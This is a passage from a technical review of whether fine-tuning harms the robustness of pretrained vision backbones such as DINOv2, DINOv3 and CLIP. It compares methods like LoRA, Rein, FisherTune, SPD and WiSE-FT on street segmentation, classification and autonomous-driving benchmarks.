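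Tang's detection results tend to show the opposite. The larger DINOv3 models have better frozen features, and the frozen ViT-L beat the smaller two on all six dental datasets. It also gained the least from full fine-tuning on every dataset. The average gain was 3.7 points for ViT-S, 4.0 for ViT-B and 2.1 for ViT-L. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain ViT-L's smaller gain, because LoRA beat full fine-tuning on all six datasets for ViT-L, compared with four for ViT-B and three for ViT-S.

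That is the best support for the claim in these experiments, since the three models belong to one family and were trained the same way. It suggests that the better the features, the greater the benefit of changing them gently. But Tang's team apparently used one learning rate for all three sizes, and larger models often need a lower one, so the rate may have been about right for ViT-S and too high for ViT-L. The pattern also doesn't hold outside detection. On the wisdom-tooth task, the gain from fine-tuning grew with model size, from 10.2 points for ViT-S to 13.6 for ViT-L.

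There is less evidence for the second half of the claim, that more general backbones suffer more harm. With correct labels and familiar test images, the clearest losses from fine-tuning, compared with a frozen backbone, are the drops of about a point or less on two dental datasets. Harm grew steadily from ImageNet pretraining to DINOv2 to DINOv3 only in the label-noise experiment, which involved training on wrong labels. The forensics result on unfamiliar collections is the most worrying for a safety-critical system, but that experiment used only DINOv3 backbones, so it can't show whether an older, less general backbone would have lost more or less.

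## Experiments with methods that limit how much fine-tuning changes

In the forensics experiment, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on photographs from other sources, but the experiment didn't include a frozen backbone. Researchers working on road scenes have compared all three on several backbones, testing with real streets absent from the training images. Some of their methods add small modules to a frozen backbone, and others train only selected weights. Two other approaches, tested mainly on classification, let every weight change. One penalises distance from the original weights during training, and the other averages the original and fine-tuned weights afterwards.

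### Added modules and selected weights

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, introduced Rein, which leaves the backbone's weights fixed and corrects the features as they pass from one layer to the next. If layer i produces patch features f, the next layer receives f + Δf. To calculate the correction Δf, Rein stores a set of trained vectors, called tokens, for each layer and compares every patch with every token:

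S = softmax(f Tᵀ / √c)

The rows of T are the tokens, and c is the length of a feature vector. For each patch, Rein assigns the tokens shares that add up to 1 and mixes the tokens in those proportions to build the patch's correction. A patch showing a pedestrian can therefore get a different mix from a patch showing road.

The first token contributes nothing to the mix, so if a patch gives it a share of 0.95, the tokens that alter the features share only the remaining 0.05. A final small layer also takes the original features as input, so this design discourages unnecessary changes without ruling them out. For ViT-L, Rein trains about 3 million weights in the backbone, roughly 1% of its size.

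FisherTune adds no modules. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FisherTune*, train about 5% of the backbone's existing weights and choose them using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to a small change in a weight. For weight n, they start from the approximation

F_n = average of (∂L/∂θ_n)²

where L is the loss. They then simulate a change of scene by randomly shifting the mean and spread of the features, which gives a second value F′_n, and score each weight by

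F_n + c |F_n − F′_n| / min(F_n, F′_n)

The factor c shrinks as the simulated change grows. Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 0.04 both with and without the change, while another goes from 0.01 to 0.03. With c = 1, the first scores 0.04 and the second 2.01. Fisher information alone would select the first weight, but FisherTune selects the second because its importance depends on how the scene looks. Zhao's team reasons that weights like this need to adapt to new scenes, while the others hold general knowledge that should be preserved.

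### From synthetic streets to real ones

Both teams trained on GTAV, a set of labelled street scenes from a video game, and tested on real street images from the Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary datasets. Wei's team attached the same kind of segmentation head to five backbones: CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE), the encoder from SAM, and EVA02. SAM is a model that outlines objects on request, and EVA02 combines masked-image training with CLIP's features.

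The table gives mIoU averaged over the three real datasets. The LoRA and FisherTune scores come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others from Wei and colleagues.

| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | LoRA | Rein | FisherTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 43.0 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| CLIP | 52.4 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| SAM | 54.2 | 56.9 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| EVA02 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 55.5 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
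| DINOv2 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 66.5 |

The frozen scores were surprisingly high for 2023. In Wei's comparison, the best specialised method averaged 47.1 with an older kind of backbone, and every frozen backbone except MAE beat it.

Full fine-tuning added 11.2 points for MAE, which had the weakest frozen features, and only 0.6 for DINOv2, which had the strongest. This fits the first half of the claim, that fine-tuning helps a more general backbone less. But FisherTune added 5.4 points for DINOv2, almost the same as for SAM, so a strong backbone can evidently still gain from adaptation even when full fine-tuning adds very little.

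These results give little support to the second half of the claim. Full fine-tuning lowered the average only for CLIP, whose frozen score was the second lowest. DINOv2, which should have been the most vulnerable, did slightly better on all three real datasets after full fine-tuning than when frozen.

### Whether MAE and EVA02 need larger changes

Zhao and colleagues report that adapters (small added modules) improved MAE and EVA02 by only 1.3 and 1.7 points, while FisherTune improved them by 4.6 and 6.6. They attribute this to the large difference between those backbones' pretraining and road segmentation. If that were right, adapters would suffice only for a backbone that already suited the task, and other backbones would need changes to their own weights.

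The paper's table doesn't support those gains. Compared with the frozen backbone, Rein added 11.3 points for MAE and 7.4 for EVA02. Compared with full fine-tuning, Rein added 0.1 points for MAE and 2.7 for EVA02, while FisherTune added 1.9 and 3.5. FisherTune's lead over Rein was largest for DINOv2, at 2.2 points, and smallest for EVA02, at about one point. If the explanation based on pretraining were correct, that order would be roughly reversed.

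The conclusion fits LoRA, which raised MAE's score by 2.2 points and lowered EVA02's by 0.7. But Rein also trains few weights, and it matched full fine-tuning on MAE, so LoRA's poor results may be due to its design or settings. Neither team measured how much each method changed the features in this comparison.

It matters which weights a method trains. Zhao's team trained DINOv2 on Cityscapes and tested it on ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The frozen backbone scored 67.5 and full fine-tuning 71.7. Training a random 5% of the weights gave 71.0, and choosing the weights by Fisher information alone gave 71.4. Choosing them by the full FisherTune score gave 77.5, close to Rein's 77.6.

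A companion test on BDD100K is less trustworthy because its frozen, fully fine-tuned and Rein scores for DINOv2 (63.3, 63.7 and 66.4) are identical to those from the separate GTAV-to-Cityscapes test. This looks like a copying error, so FisherTune's reported lead on BDD100K may not be real.

### How much the training recipe matters

*Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 65.5 for a frozen DINOv2 ViT-L, compared with 61.1 in the original study, which used the same backbone and training images. The new frozen score is higher than the original score with Rein, so the baseline improved by more than Rein had added in the original study.

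The same happened with full fine-tuning. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025), Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman fully fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT-L on GTAV and scored 71.8 on Cityscapes. In the 2023 study, full fine-tuning had scored 63.7 and Rein 66.4. FisherTune later reached 68.2. The best result for Rein++ without target images was 71.9, almost the same as the 2025 result for full fine-tuning.

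Englert's team used a different head and a low learning rate for the backbone, 0.000014, which was a tenth of the head's. Each layer's learning rate was 10% lower than the next layer's, so in a 24-layer ViT-L the first layer's rate was about 9% of the last layer's. These settings also limit how much fine-tuning changes the backbone, although the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the new head. When a restricted method beats full fine-tuning by three points, the reason may be that the full fine-tuning was poorly configured.

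The choice of training images mattered even more. When Wei's team added SYNTHIA, another synthetic street dataset, to GTAV, Rein's score on Cityscapes rose from 66.4 to 68.1. Adding a third, UrbanSyn, raised it to 78.4. The road team might therefore gain more from better synthetic images than from a more elaborate fine-tuning method.

### Penalising distance from the original weights

The simplest way to restrain full fine-tuning is to add a penalty for moving away from the downloaded weights θ₀:

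L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This method is called L2-SP. A large λ holds the weights close to their starting values, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that applying the penalty everywhere is a mistake, because some layers need to change. Their alternative, selective projection decay (SPD), checks each layer at every step. It applies the penalty only if

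−gᵀ(θ − θ₀) < 0

where g is the gradient of the task loss for that layer. Suppose training has moved a layer with a single weight from 0.40 to 0.60. If the latest gradient would raise the weight further, SPD leaves it alone. If the gradient would lower it, the earlier movement may have been a mistake, and SPD pulls the weight back.

In one experiment, Tian's team fine-tuned CLIP on clip art and tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings. The table compares the two methods at settings that left the weights equally far from their pretrained values.

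| Method | Distance moved | Clip art | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| SPD | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |

L2-SP kept the weights closer to their pretrained values but did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar images. With a much stronger penalty, the distance fell to 0.03, but accuracy fell to 27% on clip art and 15% on the unfamiliar images. Keeping changes small is therefore not enough to protect robustness, and the direction and location of the changes matter too. This also weakens the simple explanation that LoRA helps because it changes the features less.

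L2-SP did much better in a segmentation test with a small transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Tian's team fine-tuned the transformer on ordinary photographs, then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the test images. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 66.0 mIoU on clean images and 44.0 on altered ones. L2-SP scored 73.5 and 56.7, and SPD scored 74.3 and 60.1. Because both penalties also made the clean score much higher, the model fine-tuned without them had probably overfitted, and some of its apparent loss of robustness may reflect lower accuracy in general.

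### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method that needs no change to the training at all. After fine-tuning, WiSE-FT combines the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.60, that weight in the combined network is 0.50 at α = 0.5 and 0.45 at α = 0.25. The combined network is the same size as the original and takes no longer to run.

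Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks can work because fine-tuning started from the original weights and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives useless predictions.

When only a linear head has changed, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the two networks' class scores. This is the easiest case in which to see why the averaged network can beat both. The scores below are invented for illustration.

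| Image | Original | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in snow | Pedestrian 4, road 1 | Pedestrian 1, road 2 | Pedestrian 2.5, road 1.5 |
| Pavement in dry weather | Pavement 1, road 2 | Pavement 5, road 1 | Pavement 3, road 1.5 |

Each network gets a different image right, and the average gets both right because each network is more confident when it is correct. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, where the fine-tuned head favored its top class by a larger margin on ImageNet and the original head did so on shifted images.

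CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. Its text encoder turns class names into vectors that serve as the classification head. In the main experiment, Wortsman's team fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions of that dataset, including sketches and photographs of objects in unusual positions.

| CLIP ViT-L | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
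|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the head fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Original and fully fine-tuned averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging removed the trade-off in this test, but it doesn't always. With a smaller CLIP model, Tian and colleagues found that WiSE-FT raised average accuracy on shifted images by about ten points over ordinary fine-tuning but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.7% to 80.9%.

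Wortsman's team also found that two learning rates could produce models within 0.3 points of each other in ImageNet accuracy but as much as 8 points apart on shifted images. Developers who choose settings using only familiar images could easily pick the less robust model. Averaging made the result less sensitive to the choice of settings.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights requires an original model that already performs the task. A downloaded DINO backbone has no head for street classes, and averaging a trained head with an untrained one can make predictions much worse. In the earlier two-dimensional example with perfect features, the correct output is 1 for both the training and test inputs. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 gave predictions of 1 on the training input and 0.62 on the test input. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights reduced these to 0.41 and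 0.31.

A natural solution is to use LP-FT and then average the weights from before and after its fine-tuning stage. The backbone doesn't have to be pretrained with text, since Wortsman's team also applied WiSE-FT to one pretrained on labelled photographs, after matching its old classes to ImageNet's by hand. Averaging with α = 0.8 improved accuracy on shifted images by 2.2 points over fine-tuning. The experiments covered only classification, so the road team would have to test whether averaging also works with a segmentation head.

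### Whether larger pretraining sets protect robustness

Later researchers extended averaging to more than two models, a method called model soups. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, compared soups with other methods in a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. The team fine-tunes a model on one variant, measures the change in accuracy on each of the other seven, and repeats this for all eight. With n datasets, the score for fine-tuning on dataset i is

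RI_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before)

where the sum covers every dataset j other than i. A negative score means that the model became less robust on average.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a ViT-B pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet raised its average accuracy on the other ImageNet variants by 1.3 points. Linear probing raised it by 0.7 points, LoRA by 0.9, LP-FT by 2.3, WiSE-FT by 3.6 and a model soup by 3.9. The soup averaged the original model with three fine-tuned versions, two of which had been trained with penalties for forgetting. These gains suggest that fine-tuning on one unusual kind of image can improve accuracy on others when the starting model is weak.

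CLIP models pretrained on huge web collections behaved very differently. The one trained on LAION-2B, about two billion images with captions, started with the highest average accuracy of the ViT-B models in the comparison, but lost so much after ordinary fine-tuning that it ended below models pretrained on far smaller datasets. Hwang and colleagues saw the same problem in a CLIP model trained on 400 million images but not in one trained on 100 million. Linear probing was the best method in the benchmark for the LAION-2B models.

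This is the most direct support so far for the second half of the claim, because harm increased with the amount of pretraining within one family of models. But the pattern did not appear in the models pretrained on labels, which suggests it depends on the type of pretraining as well as the amount. DINO's training uses neither captions nor labels, so we can't assume the result applies to it. The fine-tuning sets were also small, so a team with many labelled images may see less harm.

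### Adding unlabelled images from the new setting

When fine-tuning images differ from those the system will process in use, another option is unsupervised domain adaptation, which adds unlabelled images of the new setting to the training data. In the version that Englert and colleagues tested, a slowly changing teacher network predicts labels for the new images, and a student network learns from both those predictions and the real labels. The method also penalises differences between the student's features and those of the original backbone, so it limits change in the features instead of the weights.

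The table compares this method with plain full fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. Both used DINOv2 ViT-L, and the scores are mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Labelled training images | Plain fine-tuning | With unlabelled Cityscapes images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTAV | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTAV, SYNTHIA and SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| GTAV, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| BDD100K | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
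| BDD100K, Mapillary and ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Domain adaptation helped less as the labelled data improved, and with three varied sets of real images it added nothing on Cityscapes. It still protected against a poor choice of synthetic data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the score by 3.8 points with plain fine-tuning but by only 0.7 with domain adaptation.

The study also shows that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model less accurate on varied scenes. Englert's team took the model already fine-tuned on three real datasets and trained it further on 186 labelled Cityscapes images. Its Cityscapes score rose from 83.0 to 83.5, but its score on WildDash2, a more varied set of driving scenes, fell from 73.9 to 71.7. When the team started from the model fine-tuned on synthetic datasets, the same 186 images improved both scores, presumably because they were the first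 labelled images of real streets it had trained on. A team that fine-tunes a road model on a few images from one city should therefore also test it on images from other places.

*Rein++* combines domain adaptation with small added modules, so only these modules and the head need to adapt. Adapting to unlabelled Cityscapes images raised its score from 71.9 to 78.2, slightly below the 79.8 that Englert's team got by adapting the whole network. The method saves storage because a company can keep a single backbone and a small set of tokens for each setting. It also uses less graphics memory, taking 31 GB to adapt a 6-billion-weight backbone, compared with more than 80 GB for conventional adaptation.

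### Adapting DINOv3 without task labels

Task labels may be part of the problem, because training on them rewards the network only for distinctions the task needs. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) adapted a DINOv3 ViT-L without task labels, using a method called FINO. FINO continues DINO-style training on images from the new field and adds information that cameras and databases already record, such as time or location. They then froze the backbone and trained a small head with the task's labels.

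For each possible value of a piece of metadata, such as each region of the world, FINO stores an average feature vector p. If an image has feature vector φ and comes from region m, the added loss is

−log [exp(φ·p_m/τ) / Σₙ exp(φ·p_n/τ)]

Reducing this loss moves the image's features closer to the average for its own region and away from the averages for other regions. For metadata that the features should ignore, FINO reverses the gradient, which trains the backbone to make the values harder to tell apart. FINO suppressed time of day on wildlife photographs. On satellite images, it encouraged the features to encode region and suppressed year.

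The table gives results on wildlife photographs (iWildCam), satellite images (FMoW), microscope images of cells (HPA) and chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR). The scores are F1 for wildlife and cells, accuracy in the worst group for satellite images, and AUROC for X-rays, all on a scale of 0 to 100. The wildlife and satellite tests used images from outside the training distribution.

| Method | Wildlife | Satellite | Cells | X-rays |
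|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv3 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| Full fine-tuning on task labels | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| DINO-style training, no metadata | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 81.7 |

Unlike the earlier forensics and X-ray studies, this study compares frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of the same DINOv3 backbone on unfamiliar images. The fully fine-tuned version scored 8.0 points lower than the frozen one on wildlife images and 4.5 lower on satellite images, but 10.4 higher on cells and 4.8 higher on X-rays, where the frozen features were a poor match for the task. The two versions had different heads, which may account for some of the differences.

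Task fit explains the wildlife result well, since frozen DINOv3 was already close to the best published score of 52.0 and had little to gain. It doesn't explain why full fine-tuning made the satellite model worse. FINO added 8.3 points to the frozen score on that task, so the features had plenty of room to improve. FINO also updated every backbone weight, so the damage must have come from how the full fine-tuning was done, not from how many weights it changed.

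To test whether the labels caused the harm, Gardès and colleagues replaced FINO's metadata with the task labels without changing the rest of the training. On satellite images the score was 48.3 or 48.5, depending on the loss, almost the same as with no guidance. The task labels added little to the self-supervised training but did not damage it. Much of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from training on labels alone, without a self-supervised loss to keep the features broad.

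Driving metadata is easy to obtain because a fleet can record the time, place and camera for every frame. But most of the evidence for FINO comes from classifying whole images, and the road team needs dense features. In the one segmentation test, the FINO researchers adapted DINOv3 on FMoW, froze it, and trained a new head on a different set of aerial images. FINO scored 62.3 mIoU, the original backbone 62.0, and the backbone fine-tuned on task labels 61.9. With a new head, the fine-tuned features were almost as useful as the originals, even though the same kind of fine-tuning had lowered performance on FMoW itself by 4.5 points.

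## Driving tests in new cities, weather and lighting

A segmentation score can be high despite errors on pedestrians, or low because of blurred building outlines that don't affect driving. Some researchers have therefore tested pretrained backbones inside systems that map the surroundings, plan a path or steer. They usually compared a frozen backbone with a different network, so their results often show that frozen features help, but not that fine-tuning would harm them.

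### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the system receives a recording of a human's drive and plans a path for the next few seconds. The tester compares the plan with the path the human took, and the plan doesn't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the system directs and generates the next camera image from the car's new position.

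Errors can build up in a closed-loop test. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and heading one degree off course is 0.17 metres off its path after one second and almost 0.9 metres after five. Its camera then shows the lane from an off-centre position that is rare in recordings of careful drivers, so the next decision may be worse. In an open-loop test, the next image comes from the human driver's position again. Open-loop tests can also penalise good driving, since giving a parked van more room than the human did counts as an error.

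Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM uses recordings from four cities. It moves a simulated car along the planned path and checks whether it collides or leaves the road, but the plan doesn't affect the camera images or other road users. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) calls this closed-loop, while *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls its own test on NAVSIM scenes open-loop. "Open-loop" is more informative here because one bad plan can't lead to another.

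### Mapping vehicles from above

A bird's-eye-view network combines images from several cameras into an overhead map that shows a planner where other vehicles are. *Robust Bird's Eye View Segmentation by Adapting DINOv2* (Barın, Aydemir and Güney, 2024) replaced the ResNet-101 in one such network, SimpleBEV, with a DINOv2 ViT-B. On nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore, the DINOv2 backbone scored 34.3 mIoU for vehicles when frozen, 41.5 with full fine-tuning and 42.3 with LoRA, the same as the original ResNet-101.

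DINOv2's general features fit this task poorly without adaptation. SimpleBEV divides the space around the car into cells and gives each cell the image feature at the point where the cell would appear. All the cells along one line of sight get the same feature, so the network has to infer from the features how far away another vehicle is. DINOv2 was not trained to predict distances in metres, and the part of the network after the backbone has only 5 million weights with which to learn this.

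Frozen DINOv2 did better in a network with a separate source of depth. In *Revisiting Birds Eye View Perception Models with Frozen Foundation Models*, Hayes, Sistu and Eising (2025) modified Lift-Splat-Shoot, which estimates the depth of each image patch before placing it on the map. They replaced its depth estimates with those of Metric3Dv2, a pretrained depth model, and then its image features with those of frozen DINOv2. The table gives the overlap score for vehicles on nuScenes.

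| Image features | Depth | All training scenes | Half the scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | EfficientNet | 33.0 | 29.1 |
| EfficientNet | Metric3Dv2 | 40.5 | 37.4 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | Metric3Dv2 | 41.9 | 40.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the depth model. DINOv2 added 1.4 points with all the training scenes and 3.0 with half of them, so its features helped more when there were fewer labels. Hayes's team didn't fine-tune DINOv2 or test it in bad conditions.

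Barın and colleagues tested their models under eight kinds of artificial corruption. Under the six that degrade the image, such as darkness, fog and motion blur, a ViT-L with LoRA kept at least 60% of its clean score. The ResNet-101 version kept less than 40% under motion blur and less than 30% in darkness. The two lost about the same share when a camera failed or frames went missing, as expected, since better features can't replace a missing image. The results show that an adapted backbone can be robust, but the corruption test included neither the frozen nor the fully fine-tuned DINOv2, so it can't establish which way of adapting the backbone is most robust.

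### Changing the weather but not the road

Recordings made in rain usually show different streets from those made in sunshine, so a planner that fails in the rain may have failed because of the road layout. To separate the effects of weather and road layout, Wang's team built a benchmark called navdream. They used an image generator to redraw 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, sunset, motion blur and toy-like computer graphics. The road, the vehicles and the recorded path stay nearly the same.

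Each plan gets a score of the form

score = (product of penalty terms) × (weighted average of other terms)

The penalty terms cover collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. They multiply an average of the scores for progress, comfort, lane keeping and the time left before a possible collision, so a plan that scores zero on any penalty term scores zero overall.

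The team tested three versions of each of three planners. The first version had the planner's original backbone. The second had the same backbone but was also trained on five of the redrawn styles, a method called domain randomisation. The third had a frozen DINOv3 backbone with 840 million weights and was trained only on ordinary images. The table gives scores out of 100 on the original scenes, then on the five styles that no version was trained on.

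| Planner | Original backbone | With domain randomisation | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5, then 76.0 | 85.2, then 81.9 | 85.7, then 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3, then 80.4 | 86.6, then 82.0 | 87.3, then 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9, then 82.9 | 87.9, then 85.2 | 87.8, then 87.2 |

With frozen DINOv3, no planner lost more than a point. But the original backbones were older, smaller networks with much less pretraining, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from freezing.

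A smaller experiment in the same study can, because it used one backbone, a DINOv3 ViT-B, both frozen and fine-tuned in the LTF planner.

| DINOv3 ViT-B | Standard NAVSIM test | navdream, original scenes | navdream, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 86.8 | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| Frozen | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 |

Fine-tuning the planner's DINOv3 backbone raised the score by 0.4 points on the standard test and did not improve it on navdream's original scenes, but lowered it by 4.6 points on the new styles. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with older backbones. LTF lost 8.5 points with its original backbone, 6.5 with the fine-tuned DINOv3 and 1.9 with the frozen one. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of DINOv3's advantage in robustness.

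Wang and colleagues may have fine-tuned the backbone at a higher learning rate than necessary. They list a rate of 0.0003 for LTF with DINOv3 and no lower rate for the backbone. Full fine-tuning went badly at that rate in the forensics experiment, and it is about 20 times the rate that worked well for Englert's team on street scenes. Wang and colleagues also didn't test any older backbone both frozen and fine-tuned, so their results support the view that fine-tuning can harm a general backbone but don't show that it would harm a less general one less.

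Frozen features had a smaller advantage on navhard, a harder NAVSIM test with some computer-rendered scenes and traffic that reacts to the car. LTF with frozen DINOv3 scored 86.6 on the standard test but only 30.4 on navhard. With domain randomisation and the original backbone, LTF scored almost the same on navhard, at 30.2, and GTRS-Dense scored 46.8, against 46.7 with frozen DINOv3. Only DiffusionDrive clearly did better with frozen DINOv3, at 33.1 against 29.5. Robustness to a change in appearance apparently doesn't remove most of the difficulty of these scenes.

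### Changing several conditions at once

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran fully closed-loop driving tests in VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from real recordings. They describe each setting by five factors: countryside or city, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained their main policies on 14 recordings of a dry summer day in the countryside with cars, then changed one, two or three factors and measured how well each policy drove.

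The table gives average success rates. The first two policies learned directly from the images without a pretrained backbone. The other three used a small transformer on top of frozen features.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Frozen DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
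| Frozen CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Frozen BLIP-2 (an image-text model) | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Pretrained features clearly helped, by more than 35 points when three factors changed. The study didn't fine-tune DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, so the gain may come entirely from pretraining, and fine-tuned versions might have done as well or better.

The frozen policies did better with three changes than with two, and the individual settings help explain this. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded 98.7% of the time with three changes (winter, snow and animals), but only 60.6% of the time with a single change from countryside to city. When the city was also dark, success rose to 84.8%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may restore useful edges in the image. Alternatively, the night recordings may show easier streets, because VISTA starts from real drives and, unlike navdream, can't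 redraw the same street at another hour.

BLIP-2 averages 88.5% overall but reaches only 60.6% in daytime city traffic. Adding night recordings from the countryside to the training data raised the daytime city result to 70.1% and lowered the result in the original setting by less than two points. A table of results for each condition could be more useful to the road team than the average, because it would show which recordings to collect next.

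### From Boston to Singapore and back

A new city changes both the appearance of the scene and the road layout, and sometimes the traffic rules. For example, cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues trained a planner called LAW on nuScenes recordings from one of these cities and ran open-loop tests on recordings from the other. They tried a Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels and three self-supervised backbones: DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE), and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image.

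Each table entry gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, followed by the share of plans that would have led to a collision. The self-supervised backbones are the publicly released versions, which differ in size.

| Backbone | Boston to Boston | Singapore to Singapore | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
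| Swin | 0.60, 0.32% | 0.87, 0.58% | 5.86, 6.19% | 1.11, 0.62% |
| I-JEPA, frozen | 0.60, 0.34% | 0.70, 0.31% | 5.87, 1.76% | 0.78, 0.57% |
| I-JEPA, fine-tuned | 0.59, 0.29% | 0.73, 0.37% | 3.61, 5.00% | 5.60, 3.49% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.53, 0.58% | 3.70, 3.94% | 3.76, 4.94% | 3.81, 6.73% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 2.38, 2.01% | 3.69, 3.90% | 3.50, 3.48% | 3.80, 6.80% |
| MAE, frozen | 1.32, 0.75% | 3.17, 3.65% | 4.13, 5.37% | 3.43, 5.64% |
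| MAE, fine-tuned | 0.99, 0.48% | 2.46, 1.50% | 3.63, 4.98% | 2.66, 1.14% |

The Swin planner's error grew almost tenfold when it moved from Boston to Singapore, but only by a factor of 1.3 in the other direction. The average of the two ratios, about 5.5, is a poor estimate for either direction.

Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. It improved the MAE planner on both measures in both directions. With I-JEPA, it brought the Boston-trained planner closer to the human's path in Singapore but nearly tripled its collision rate, and it made the Singapore-trained planner's error in Boston seven times as large. DINOv2's results barely changed in planners trained in Singapore and got worse in those trained and tested in Boston. DINOv2 also did badly when the planner trained on both cities, with an error of about 2.65 metres whether frozen or fine-tuned, compared with 0.69 for Swin. This is more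 likely due to a problem with the training than to a lack of useful features. Naeinian's team ran each experiment once, so even a difference as large as I-JEPA's might come from one bad run.

The study measures robustness by dividing the error in the new city by the error in the home city. By this measure, fine-tuning made DINOv2 more robust in Singapore, lowering the ratio from 2.46 to 1.47, but mainly because its error in Boston, the home city, rose from 1.53 to 2.38 metres. A planner that drives badly in both cities can therefore have a low ratio.

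The study's best ratio from Boston to Singapore was 1.20, achieved with a small I-JEPA backbone that the team pretrained on nuScenes and then froze. With the planner trained in Boston, the error was 0.79 metres there and 0.95 in Singapore. But when the planner trained in Singapore with the same backbone, the errors were 2.50 metres there and 3.50 in Boston, both about three times Swin's. The 1.20 is uncertain because the paper's supplement gives the Boston error as 1.38 metres. The team also doesn't mention leaving the test city out of pretraining, so the pretraining data may have included unlabelled images of Singapore's streets. The same concern applies to the street images in the DINO family's pretraining data.

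The NAVSIM tests add Las Vegas and Pittsburgh and allow a broader comparison of frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2. The next table gives each planner's average score in the three cities it did not train on, calculated for this report from the study's city-by-city results. Higher scores are better. One planner combines cameras with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and the other uses only cameras.

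| Training city | Lidar, frozen | Lidar, fine-tuned | Cameras only, frozen | Cameras only, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.4 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| Las Vegas | 56.2 | 56.1 | 52.7 | 53.1 |
| Pittsburgh | 58.9 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Singapore | 40.3 | 26.9 | 49.1 | 50.2 |

Fine-tuning scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, by at most 3.1 points, and lower in the other three, by up to 13.4. The largest loss looks like the trade-off in Kumar's theory, because the same fine-tuning raised the score within Singapore from 38.7 to 44.0. Singapore also had the least training data, under six hours. But for the camera-only planner from Boston, fine-tuning also lowered the score within Boston, from 65.4 to 62.6, so distribution shift can't be the whole explanation.

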